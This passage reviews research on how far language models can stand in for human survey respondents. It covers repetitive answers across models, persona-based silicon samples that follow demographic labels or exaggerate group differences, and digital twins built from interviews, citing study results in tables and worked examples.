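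For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. By comparison, randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

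Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that most such random pairs respond to different requests. A metaphor about time and an advertisement for phone cases will be dissimilar whoever writes them. A fairer comparison uses two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and that between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Two answers can therefore score high and still differ in content. But the pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the stricter comparison does not account for all the repetition.

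Their more serious objection is that the original study collected no human answers. In the critics' own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. People have made this comparison since Heraclitus. Without knowing how many people would make it when given the same request, one can't say whether the models are less varied than people or have simply learned what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot study but suspected that language models had written most of them, and they left open whether the hivemind is real.

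### Written answers from people and models

A month later, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) added a comparison with human answers in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They took 390 requests in 13 languages from a public collection of conversations, for which about three volunteers had answered each request. They then gathered 50 answers per request from each of 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

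| Two answers to the same request | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

Resampling a model resembles re-asking one person, so the fairest comparison is between the last two rows. Different models' answers were more alike than different people's, but the difference of 0.093 is less than half of what one gets by comparing one model's repeated answers with different people's. The human figure is far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues gave for scale, which supports the critics' earlier complaint about that reference. But it is still below the figure for different models, which supports Jiang's main claim.

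Models' answers were more alike than people's in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque. The variety in Basque probably reflects the models' weak command of the language rather than greater imagination. Models that translated well into a language tended to write less varied answers in it, and Basque was among the models' worst languages for translation. Outside English, some of the smallest models also produced incoherent text, which lowers the similarity score without adding any ideas.

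Davey and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on the embedding model. For repeated answers from one model, two other embedding models gave similar results, as did a count of shared four-character sequences, which uses no embeddings. The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, but cutting every text to 500 characters hardly changed that count. The evidence is therefore strong that one model repeats itself more than different people repeat each other. The comparison between different models used only one embedding model and three people per request, so the exact size of the difference is much less certain.

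One-word answers avoid the problem because they either match or don't. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, eight times per category. The models said "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree. In an older study of American undergraduates, 31% named an oak first. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories that the two studies shared. The tasks differed, since the students listed as many examples as they could, but that would not easily explain the gap of 64 percentage points for oak.

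One of the exceptions shows that people can be more uniform when they share a situation. When asked to name a country, 66% of the students named the United States, where they lived. The models named it twice in 820 answers and were more likely to pick Japan, France or Canada.

Creativity tests also show more similarity between models than between people. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, found that models' answers were much more alike than people's, even after controlling for the answers' structure. The models came from seven companies and included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B, according to *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025). One of the tests asks for words as different from each other as possible. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) cites a finding that "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of models' sets of answers to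 it. "Ocean" may be an excellent choice within any one set, so scoring each set separately would miss the repetition.

### Sentences that readers highlight

Most of these studies compare models with people who were also following instructions, which may make people more alike than they normally are. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) looked instead at what people had highlighted on web pages for their own purposes. They had 2,523 sets of highlights from 120 documents and asked 18 models to rank the sentences in those documents by importance.

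In a typical document of 70 sentences, from which each reader and model chose 14, two readers had 4.1 choices in common, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7. Much of this overlap arises because readers and models both favour certain positions and sentence lengths. After adjusting for those preferences, the two readers shared 0.6 more sentences than expected and the two models shared 2.8 more. These two models agreed unusually closely, as the median pair of models shared only about 1.3 more sentences than expected.

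The comparison isn't quite even. The researchers used each model's top choices, but had to pick at random from the highlights of readers who had marked too many sentences. When they treated GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 in the same way, the gap between these models and the readers halved. The models were also all given the same task, whereas one reader may have been revising for an exam and another looking for a quotation. Such differences in purpose are part of how people vary, but models given only one purpose couldn't reproduce them.

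Pairs of the smallest models agreed no more than pairs of readers did. Two models from 2026 agreed about three times as much as two from 2024, but more of the newer models were large commercial systems, so the study can't separate the effect of age from those of size and type. The trend gives little reason to expect that models will become more varied on their own as they improve.

### Whether several models make a population

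If one model resembles one participant, a researcher might try to build a sample by asking many models. This works only if the models differ from each other in the ways that people do.

There is good evidence that models differ from one another. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how positive a word is or how strongly it suggests a gender. They repeated each rating five times to separate lasting differences from noise. They then broke down the variance in nearly the same way as for the human ratings above, with models in place of people. On average, consensus about the words accounted for 32.1% of the variance. Another 16.9% came from lasting quirks in how a particular model rated a particular word. These quirks accounted for 4.8% of the variance in ratings of positivity and 34.0% in ratings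 of gender association. A model's quirks on one scale were also easier to predict from its own quirks on the other scales than from another model's quirks.

In a simpler example from Parikh's census, Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" all eight times it was asked for a cheese, while the usual answer among models was cheddar. This resembles a person's lasting preference in that it isn't sampling noise.

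But the census also shows how little the answers of a group of such models can vary. Parikh gave each model one vote, its most frequent answer, and calculated the "effective number" of answers in 14 categories, meaning the number of equally popular answers that would be just as varied. The effective number was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for people. Even models that didn't give the most common answer tended to agree on the alternative. When models didn't name ketchup as a condiment, 91% of their answers were mustard. Orange was the first fruit that came to mind for 14% of the students, but it made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

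Models from rival companies may not give independent answers. In Nakayashiki and Watanabe's study, answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agreed with each other twice as much as repeated answers from the older GPT-4o did.

These findings are compatible because the two studies measure different things. Models can have stable quirks in how they rate thousands of words and still give the same answer when asked to name a tree. The quirks also need not resemble human ones. Kriegmair and Wulff compared the models' ratings with average human ratings, so their results can't show whether any model rates words as an individual person does. Even if each of the ten models did, a pollster who wanted 1,000 respondents would have to simulate the other 990 with persona prompts.

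## Comparisons between social groups within a country

Researchers usually build a silicon sample by writing one persona prompt for each participant in a real survey, so both samples contain the same number of retired nurses and young Republicans. If the silicon sample also reproduced the participants' opinions, a pollster could find out how renters differ from homeowners without interviewing either group.

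### Algorithmic fidelity

The idea of the silicon sample comes from *Out of One, Many*, which Argyle, Busby and colleagues published in 2023. They thought that GPT-3 had learned the biases of many different groups, and that the right prompt could bring out any one of them. Many researchers at the time described a model's bias as a single overall lean. Argyle and colleagues hoped to find that GPT-3 had "algorithmic fidelity", which a model has to the extent that the relationships it has learned between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances mirror those within human groups.

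They proposed four criteria. People should be unable to tell simulated answers from human ones. Someone who reads an answer should be able to work out the main facts about the person in the prompt. The answer should follow naturally from the prompt in tone and content. Finally, answers, demographics and behaviour should be related as they are in human data. For instance, churchgoing should go with voting Republican about as often as it does in real life. A good novelist could meet the first three criteria with invented characters, but the fourth requires knowledge of a real population.

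Judges thought that people had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists of words describing Democrats and Republicans, and 61.7% of the lists that people had in fact written. For the fourth criterion, the researchers turned the survey answers of participants in the American National Election Studies into short first-person life stories, each ending in an unfinished sentence about the person's vote. GPT-3's completions correlated with the votes people reported in 2012, 2016 and 2020 at 0.90 to 0.94. Chen and colleagues call the paper the "optimistic anchor" of research on simulated respondents.

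The voting result is less remarkable because the life stories included the person's party and ideology. Americans who call themselves strong Republicans nearly always vote Republican, so GPT-3 could predict most votes correctly from party and ideology alone.

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) later tested ChatGPT, producing the simulated voters described earlier. Their average ratings were realistic, but they differed too little from each other.

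### Groups that early models missed

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine language models with 60 demographic groups in the United States. The researchers took about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from Pew's surveys of Americans and recorded the probability each model gave to every option. When the models were not assigned a persona, their answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. Instructing a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not eliminate the difference.

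According to New Statesman (2026), models tuned with human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans than untuned models did. All the models represented Mormons and widows poorly.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo et al., 2024) tested 39 models and found a reason why models seem closer to some groups than to others. Once the researchers corrected for the models' bias towards options in certain positions or with certain letters, the models gave each option a similar probability. The answers of such a model will seem closest to those of whichever group is most evenly divided, so a poor match with widows or Mormons need not mean that they wrote too little of the training text.

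Suppose one group splits 50 to 50 on a yes-or-no question and another splits 90 to 10. A model that has learned nothing about either group, and gives each answer a probability of 50%, matches the first group exactly and misses the second by 40 percentage points. The model fails to represent the second group, but its agreement with the first is not evidence that it learned from that group's writing. Later models often give nearly all their probability to one answer, so the result may not apply to them.

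### Members of a group and outsiders

A model may also have learned about a group from people outside it. People writing on the web rarely state their race, sex or disability. The phrase "a blind woman" is often written by somebody else describing one, so a model told to answer as a blind woman may draw on what sighted people write.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared answers from four models, including GPT-4, with those of 3,200 human participants across 16 identities. Some participants answered questions as members of their own group, while others answered as they imagined a member of that group would. For several identities, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers. Simulated answers like these could still be useful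 for studying stereotypes, but they would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the group thinks.

The models' answers for any one group also varied less than the answers of its members. The researchers called this "flattening", but others have since used the word to mean something different.

### New tests of simulated panels

The Pew Research Center regularly surveys the same panel of Americans, so it can compare simulated people with the originals. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) explains that Pew gave a language model each panelist's demographic profile and earlier answers, then asked it to complete new questionnaires as that person. Smith reported in September 2026 that the simulated panelists exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults. Those for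 Republicans would be expected if post-training still moves models towards liberal opinion, as it seemed to in 2023.

Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports the opposite result. An AI polling system called THESEUS was off by 6.6 points for the whole sample, but by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. It pulled every group towards an even split, which made the parties look more alike. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in finding fault with simulated respondents.

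Its test shows that these errors are not ordinary sampling noise. Going from 500 simulated respondents to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. The same increase in a poll of real people would reduce the random error by about two-thirds.

The widest test so far, *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026), compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health and crime to technology and values. It grouped people by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, and income or employment. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group.

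A model can fail this low standard even if it correctly predicts which group is more favourable. Suppose 45% of homeowners and 55% of renters support a policy, and the groups are equally large. The overall average of 50% is then wrong by 5 points for each group. A model that predicts 35% and 65% is wrong by 10 points for each, although it has the direction right. A model that predicts 48% and 52% makes the groups too similar but is wrong by only 3 points for each, so it still beats the average. Making groups too similar therefore can't by itself explain Ratto's result. The models must also have exaggerated some differences, reversed some, or been wrong about the general level of support.

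Errors in the general level of the answers can be large. In the study by Wang and colleagues, between 22% and 51% of the simulated answers, depending on the language model, would have had to change for the simulated sample to match the real one. The figure was about 2% for a conventional statistical model trained on other people's answers to the same questions.

Ratto also found lower accuracy for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The models rarely identified which groups differed most from each other, and different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. A researcher therefore can't use the bias measured in one model to correct another.

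*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante and Verelst, 2025) reports better results from comparing 189,696 simulated profiles with a Chilean survey. The answers to questions about trust were more than 90% accurate, and agreement was best for people aged 45 to 59, but results varied considerably between questions. Accuracy also depends on how divided people are. If 92% of a population distrusted political parties, a model that answered "distrust" for everyone would be 92% accurate without identifying any of the other 8%.

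### The regrouping test

When a simulated sample does reproduce a difference between groups, the model may have worked it out from what it knows about each person, or it may simply have responded to words such as "Catholic" and "income over $100,000". Wang and colleagues found a way to tell. (Aspen Wang, who led the study, is not the Wang who worked with Morgenstern and Dickerson.)

They used Americans' answers to a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality and a 2023 international survey on national identity. They tested eleven open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received eight of a person's answers and predicted that person's answer to a different question, giving a probability for each option. In some runs, the prompt also included a demographic profile of the person, with 15 facts such as age, income and religion.

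The researchers then looked at real differences between groups, counting only those of at least 5 percentage points that chance could not easily explain. The Pew survey had 1,281 of them. With the eight answers alone, the median model reproduced 22.6% of these differences. With the profile as well, it reproduced 41.8%. Most researchers would have taken this as evidence that the profile helped the models understand the respondents. The regrouping test works as follows:

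1. Shuffle the profiles, so that all the respondents keep their own eight answers but receive somebody else's profile. One prompt might combine the answers of Ana, who earns $120,000, with the profile of Ben, who earns $40,000.
2. Have the model predict an answer from each mixed prompt, for instance whether the person owns shares.
3. Sort the predictions by the respondents' real incomes. The prediction made from Ana's answers goes into the high-income group. Calculate the gap between high and low earners.
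4. Sort the same predictions by the income stated in the prompt. The prediction made from Ana's answers now goes into the low-income group. Calculate the gap again.

A model that relies mainly on what people have said will show larger gaps when the researcher sorts by real income than by the income in the prompt. The reverse will be true of a model that relies mainly on the label, a pattern Wang and colleagues call "label-following".

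People with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own shares, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. In the median model's predictions, the gap was 51 points when the researchers sorted people by the income given in the prompt, but 2 points when they sorted them by their real incomes.

The table gives the share of real group differences that survived the shuffling across all questions.

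| Predictions and how the researchers sorted them | Economic inequality survey | National identity survey |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, by people's real groups | 12% | 12% |
| Language models, by the profile in the prompt | 36% | 25% |
| Language models that saw no profile, by the shuffled profiles | about 1% | about 1% |
| Statistical model, by people's real groups | 27% | 15% |

The third row is a check on the method. It would show any differences created by sorting people into random groups, and it shows almost none.

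A mixed prompt is arguably contradictory, and a sensible reader who saw Ana's answers beside Ben's income would also have to decide which to believe. The statistical model in the last row, which learned from real respondents, also followed the label to some extent. But in the inequality survey it retained more than twice as many of the real differences as the language models did, so the eight answers contained useful information that the language models largely missed.

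A run without contradictory prompts supports the same conclusion. When the models received people's own profiles but none of their earlier answers, they reproduced 40% of the differences in the inequality survey. Adding eight real answers raised this to only 41.8%.

These results weaken a common argument for silicon samples. Researchers often validate such samples by checking that they reproduce known differences between groups, a test close to the fourth criterion of Argyle and colleagues. A model can pass much of this test by responding to group labels. The test is especially weak when the label nearly determines the answer, as party does for voting.

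Models may also respond to demographic labels that make no difference among people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) swapped the demographic fields in prompts and found that models reacted to every field, and that some of the resulting differences had no support in human data. A company that used these simulated respondents to check another system for bias could get a reassuring result that reflected only such unsupported differences.

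### Exaggeration and flattening

Recent studies seem to contradict each other about whether models make groups too different or too similar.

| Study | Simulated respondents | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude and Llama models, US social attitudes | Typically 1.3 to 4.1 times too large, depending on the model |
| Smith | Simulated Pew panelists | Too large |
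| Wang and colleagues | Eleven open-weight models, inequality and national identity | Typically about a fifth of their real size |
| Verasight | THESEUS, political polling | Too small between parties |
| Ratto | Three leading models, seven topics | Too large or too small, depending on the topic |

Part of the confusion comes from the word "flattening", which has been used for two problems that can occur separately in a simulation. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson used it when the members of one group were too similar to each other, and Wang, Shan and Ku used it when two groups were too similar to each other.

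In an invented example, ten homeowners and ten renters rate a rent cap from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), and three simulations are meant to reproduce their answers.

| | Ten homeowners | Ten renters | Gap between averages | Variance explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 11% |
| Right averages | All 2 | All 3 | 1 | 100% |
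| Caricature | All 1 | All 5 | 4 | 100% |
| No group difference | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 0 | 0% |

The simulation that matches each group's average exactly also matches the gap between the groups. But it gives the right answer for only four of the 20 people, two homeowners and two renters. It leaves out the homeowner who strongly supports the cap and the three renters who strongly oppose it.

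The last column shows the share of the variation in answers that is associated with group membership. Among the real people, the homeowners' average is half a point below the overall average and the renters' is half a point above, so the variance between groups is 0.25. The total variance is 2.35, which makes the share 11%. In the simulation with the right averages, the variance between groups is still 0.25, but answers don't vary within each group, so the share rises to 100%. Making the members of each group too similar makes group membership seem more important, even though the gap between the averages hasn't changed.

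The way researchers collect a model's answers can also turn differences that are too small into ones that are too large. Suppose 80% of one party and 30% of the other support a policy, a real gap of 50 points. A model gives members of the first party a 60% chance of supporting it and members of the second a 45% chance. Researchers who compare these probabilities find a gap of only 15 points. If every simulated person instead gives the more likely answer, the whole first party supports the policy and the whole second party opposes it, so the gap is 100 points.

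Wang and colleagues compared probabilities, whereas Pew took one answer from each simulated person. Wang and colleagues point out that taking single answers can make a common attitude look nearly unanimous, which would account for both of Pew's main findings about groups. This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the models that Chen and colleagues tested still overstated the influence of group membership when asked for probabilities.

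Language models also reproduce group differences better on some subjects than on others. Wang and colleagues divided the inequality questions into those about people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, and those about their attitudes, such as what the government should do. The median language model reproduced 76% of the group differences in circumstances but only 22% of those in attitudes. The statistical model reproduced 92% and 77%, so attitudes were harder to predict but still largely predictable. Circumstances may be easier for a model that follows group labels, because savings depend heavily on income and age, while opinions vary widely within every income bracket and age group.

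The language models sometimes predicted the wrong direction for differences in attitudes. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that providing an adequate retirement income is not the federal government's responsibility, but seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so. In the survey about national identity, people of Mexican origin were more likely than people of English origin to regard American ancestry as important for being truly American, but six models predicted the opposite. The statistical model reversed neither difference. The language models' predictions resemble guesses someone might make from stereotypes about religion and immigration.

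White respondents were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to think that reducing economic inequality should not be a priority for the federal government. Seven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, even when the prompt included each person's race. A researcher who relied on these models would report that Black and White Americans largely agree on this question.

Ratto's results suggest that simulated samples can be unreliable even for questions about people's circumstances. On some questions, the models erased group differences in access to services and other lived experience, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. Perhaps income predicts who owns shares much better than any demographic label predicts who had trouble seeing a doctor. Whatever the reason, a pollster can't tell from a question's subject alone which way a model will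 be wrong.

In the study by Wang and colleagues, the larger model in each family reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the group differences in the inequality survey than the smaller one did. The best models, including commercial ones such as GPT-6.1 Terra, reproduced about 60% of the differences, while the statistical model reproduced 82%. Chen and colleagues, however, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the importance of group membership more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

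The two results can be reconciled. Wang and colleagues counted a difference as reproduced if it was large enough to detect and went in the right direction, even if it was too large. A model that tripled every real difference would therefore receive a perfect score. Larger models may have learned more about which groups lean which way without learning how small the differences often are.

### Identity as destiny

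A more basic objection is that a persona prompt giving only a person's age, race, sex and party encourages the model to treat these facts as determining the answer. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson warned that such prompts can make an identity look like a fixed essence shared by everyone who has it.

Chen and colleagues measured the problem by calculating the share of variance that group membership explains, as in the last column of the rent-cap example. They compared simulated participants with real ones from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Political views explained about 10% of the real variation in attitudes to men's and women's roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. Real participants' confidence in banks hardly depended on their politics. In each of seven political groups, between 13% and 24% had a great deal of confidence in banks.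 Political views explained about 1.5% of the real variation in this confidence, but up to 67% of the simulated variation.

When Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to identify the group with the most extreme view on each American question, it picked the wrong group half the time. A campaign or company that relied on such a simulation could easily choose the wrong audience. Models do considerably worse with uncommon combinations, such as Black Republicans, perhaps because the two labels suggest different answers.

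Defenders of persona prompts can reply that demographics predict individual answers weakly in human data too. In the rent-cap example, the best guess for a homeowner is 1, which is right for five of the ten. The best guess for a renter is 1 or 5, each of which is right for three of the ten. Someone who knew each person's group and how that group had answered, but nothing else, would still guess wrong for 12 of the 20 people. It would be unfair to blame a model for not overcoming this limit, and predicting an individual's answers takes much more than a demographic profile.

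This is a good reply to the complaint that personas get individuals wrong, but it does little to justify the exaggerated differences between groups. If age and party predict little about a person, simulated people of the same age and party should disagree with each other about as much as real ones do. When politics explains two-thirds of the variation in simulated respondents' confidence in banks, the model is using a weak predictor as if it were a strong one.

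The reply also doesn't help with averages for whole groups, where individual quirks largely cancel out. Ratto's models predicted those averages less accurately than the overall average did. The statistical model in the study by Wang and colleagues recovered most of the real group differences from the same profiles and answers that the language models received, so a shortage of information can't be the main reason for the language models' errors. But the statistical model had to learn from other people's answers to the same question, which a pollster with a new question doesn't have.

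## Comparisons between particular people and models of them

A digital twin gives the model much more information about a person than a demographic profile does, often a long interview or the person's answers to several hundred questions. Researchers hope this information will reveal opinions that can't be guessed from age, race and party.

### How researchers build and score a twin

Most digital twins are ordinary language models with very long prompts. The prompt contains the person's record, followed by new questions, the possible answers and an instruction to answer as this person would. The person has already answered these questions, but the researchers leave those answers out of the prompt and later compare them with the twin's.

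Holding out the answer isn't always enough. If a woman has told an interviewer that she is divorced, a survey question about her marital status only tests whether the model can find the passage. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, therefore screened 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions and dropped 27 survey questions that the interview more or less repeated. (Joon Sung Park, who led this study, is not the Park who found GPT-3.5's "correct answer" effect.)

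A digital twin's accuracy means little without a baseline. Always giving the most common answer is much harder to beat than random guessing, even though it requires no knowledge of the individual. For ratings, the equivalent baseline is the item's mean. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personality scores from their writing. Many models' estimates stayed close to a typical person's scores, which can keep the average error low without capturing anyone in particular.

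Even people don't match their own earlier answers perfectly, so researchers also measure retest agreement by asking the same people again, usually a few weeks later. They can then calculate how much of the distance between the modal answer and retest agreement a twin closes:

share closed = (twin − modal answer) / (retest agreement − modal answer)

Many reports divide a digital twin's accuracy by how often people repeat their own answers when asked again, which makes twins look better. If the most common answer is right 60% of the time and people repeat 80% of their answers, a model that gives everyone the most common answer, using no information about individuals, scores 75%.

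Retest agreement is a benchmark that a model can exceed. Suppose a man gives his settled answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and the opposite answer 10% of the time. Any two of his answers will agree 82% of the time, but a model that always gave his settled answer would match him 90% of the time.

### Twins made from two-hour interviews

The most encouraging results come from Park's team, which first released its study in 2024 with GPT-4o and revised it in November 2026 with Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. Its script, taken from the American Voices Project, covered life stories, work, health, money and politics, and the interviewer added its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part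 in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The table shows the results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The last column applies the formula above.

| What the prediction is based on | Accuracy | Share of the distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | |
| Modal answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| A paragraph people wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 2% |
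| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Interview and other survey answers, fine-tuned open model | 75.2% | 79% |
| People's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Knowing a person's demographics, which here included party and ideology, was barely more useful than knowing nothing about them. Interviews and survey answers both helped a great deal, and each provided information that the other lacked.

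The fine-tuned model, Qwen3.5-27B, and a conventional statistical model both had an advantage because they had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. The statistical model, which used survey answers and demographics, reached 72.6%. Opus 5.5 did as well as the statistical model without seeing anyone's answers to those questions.

Some of the success comes from finding or inferring answers from what people said in their interviews. Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 go through 200 of the interviews, and it found that people had stated their answers to about 10% of the survey questions and implied them for another 31%. Someone who has been on disability benefits for 17 years, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. People stated or implied 70% of their answers about facts and behaviour, but only 26% of those about politics. Accordingly, twins made from interviews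 did better on facts than twins made from survey answers, but worse on attitudes. Even where an interview contained no clear clue, its twin was about 5 points more accurate than one based on demographics.

Removing a random 80% of each interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it to 68.7%. Most of the useful information therefore seems to be in what people said rather than how they said it.

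Three of the researchers are cofounders of Simile, the startup that sells digital twins, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

### How one person's answers fit together

Twins can be accurate individually and still form an unrealistic population. Park and colleagues checked for eight distortions that earlier studies had found in simulated samples. The table compares twins based on demographics with twins based on interviews and survey answers.

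| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | People | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in item means, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between the distributions of answers, in steps on the scale | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Average strength of the correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
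| Share of variation along a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% | 64% |
| Average strength of the correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Excess of money-maximising choices in games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

Richer records closed about half the gap or somewhat more for seven of the eight measures, but eliminated none of the distortions. For instance, experimental effects were still typically about five times too large.

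Three of the measures concern the relations between a person's answers to different questions. The twins roughly reproduced which attitudes occur together. Across all pairs of questions, the correlations in the twins' answers matched the pattern of those in people's answers at 0.93. But the twins' correlations were too strong, so a twin's answer to one question predicted its answer to another better than a real person's would.

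Suppose, as a simplified case, that two attitudes each have a correlation of 0.5 with ideology and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other will be only 0.25, because many liberals and conservatives depart from the expected view on one issue or the other. A model that infers both attitudes from ideology alone will produce a correlation of 1. One participant told the interviewer "I am very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations", and Opus 5.5 treated this as enough to infer the participant's view of the death penalty. The guess is sensible, but a population made of such guesses will contain too few liberals who support the death penalty.

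The conventional statistical model also exaggerated the correlations between questions. Any best guess leaves out the unpredictable part of an answer, and this part weakens the correlations in real people's answers. Correlations were 1.45 times as strong in the statistical model's predictions as in people's answers, 1.74 times as strong for the twins given interviews and survey answers, and 2.83 times as strong for the demographic twins. So a large part of the remaining exaggeration in the best twins would probably occur with any method that gives one best guess per question.

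### Economic games

The interviews and survey answers did not make the twins better at predicting what people did with money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error across five games was 0.27 for demographic twins and 0.29 for twins with the full record. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. When people made the choices again two weeks later, their answers differed from their first ones by 0.21.

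In the trust game, for example, a player can send any part of $3 to a partner. The amount triples, and the partner decides how much to return. People sent 68% on average, and the twins with the full record sent 52%. In another game, people put 74% of their money into a common pool and the twins put in 56%. When the prompt contained no personal information, Opus 5.5 chose 50% in both games, so the personal records moved the model from its default by only 2 percentage points in the first game and 6 in the second.

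Park and colleagues call the remaining distortion "hyper-rationality", meaning that simulated people stick too closely to the choices that earn them the most. The name doesn't fit the trust game, where partners returned 47% of the tripled amount. Every dollar sent brought back about $1.41, so a cautious player who sent only part of their money earned less than one who sent it all.

The simplest explanation for the lack of progress is that the records contained little relevant information. No one had said in an interview how they would play, and Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. People may also describe themselves as generous but not act that way when they have to give something up.

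### Nineteen studies with new questions

A second group of researchers reached a much more pessimistic conclusion using Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the first digital twins (models of individual participants) made from these data had an accuracy of 71.7%, or about 88% of retest agreement, the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers. The twins also reproduced about half of the behavioural effects tested. But when Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the evaluation, predicting the average answer to each question for everyone reached 92.6% of retest agreement, compared with 89.0% for the twins.

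Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies on topics including hiring algorithms, privacy, misinformation and luxury goods. The studies had 164 preregistered outcomes. The twins, mainly based on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions as the 1,784 people who took part.

| What the prompt contained | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
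|---|---|---|
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No prompt (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's, so an answer of 6 scores 0.833 if the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale. This is why even random answers reach 0.629. By this measure, twins given the full record, with its hundreds of additional answers, did not differ significantly from twins given demographics alone.

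The full records did improve the correlation across people. Peng and colleagues show how correlation can improve without the error shrinking, using the example of two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins with only demographic data might answer 3 for both, while twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control. A company could use that information to decide which customers to contact first, although it would be wrong about how any of them feels.

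A correlation of 0.20 is still weak, accounting for about 4% of the differences between people. Part of the remainder must be noise, but participants in the new studies answered each question only once, so their answers can't be used to estimate how much. Ahn and colleagues estimated the noise from the questions that Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice. After subtracting the item means, they found that 39% of the variance was noise and 6% came from people's general tendency to give higher or lower answers. The other 55% was person-by-question effects, or people's lasting opinions about particular questions.

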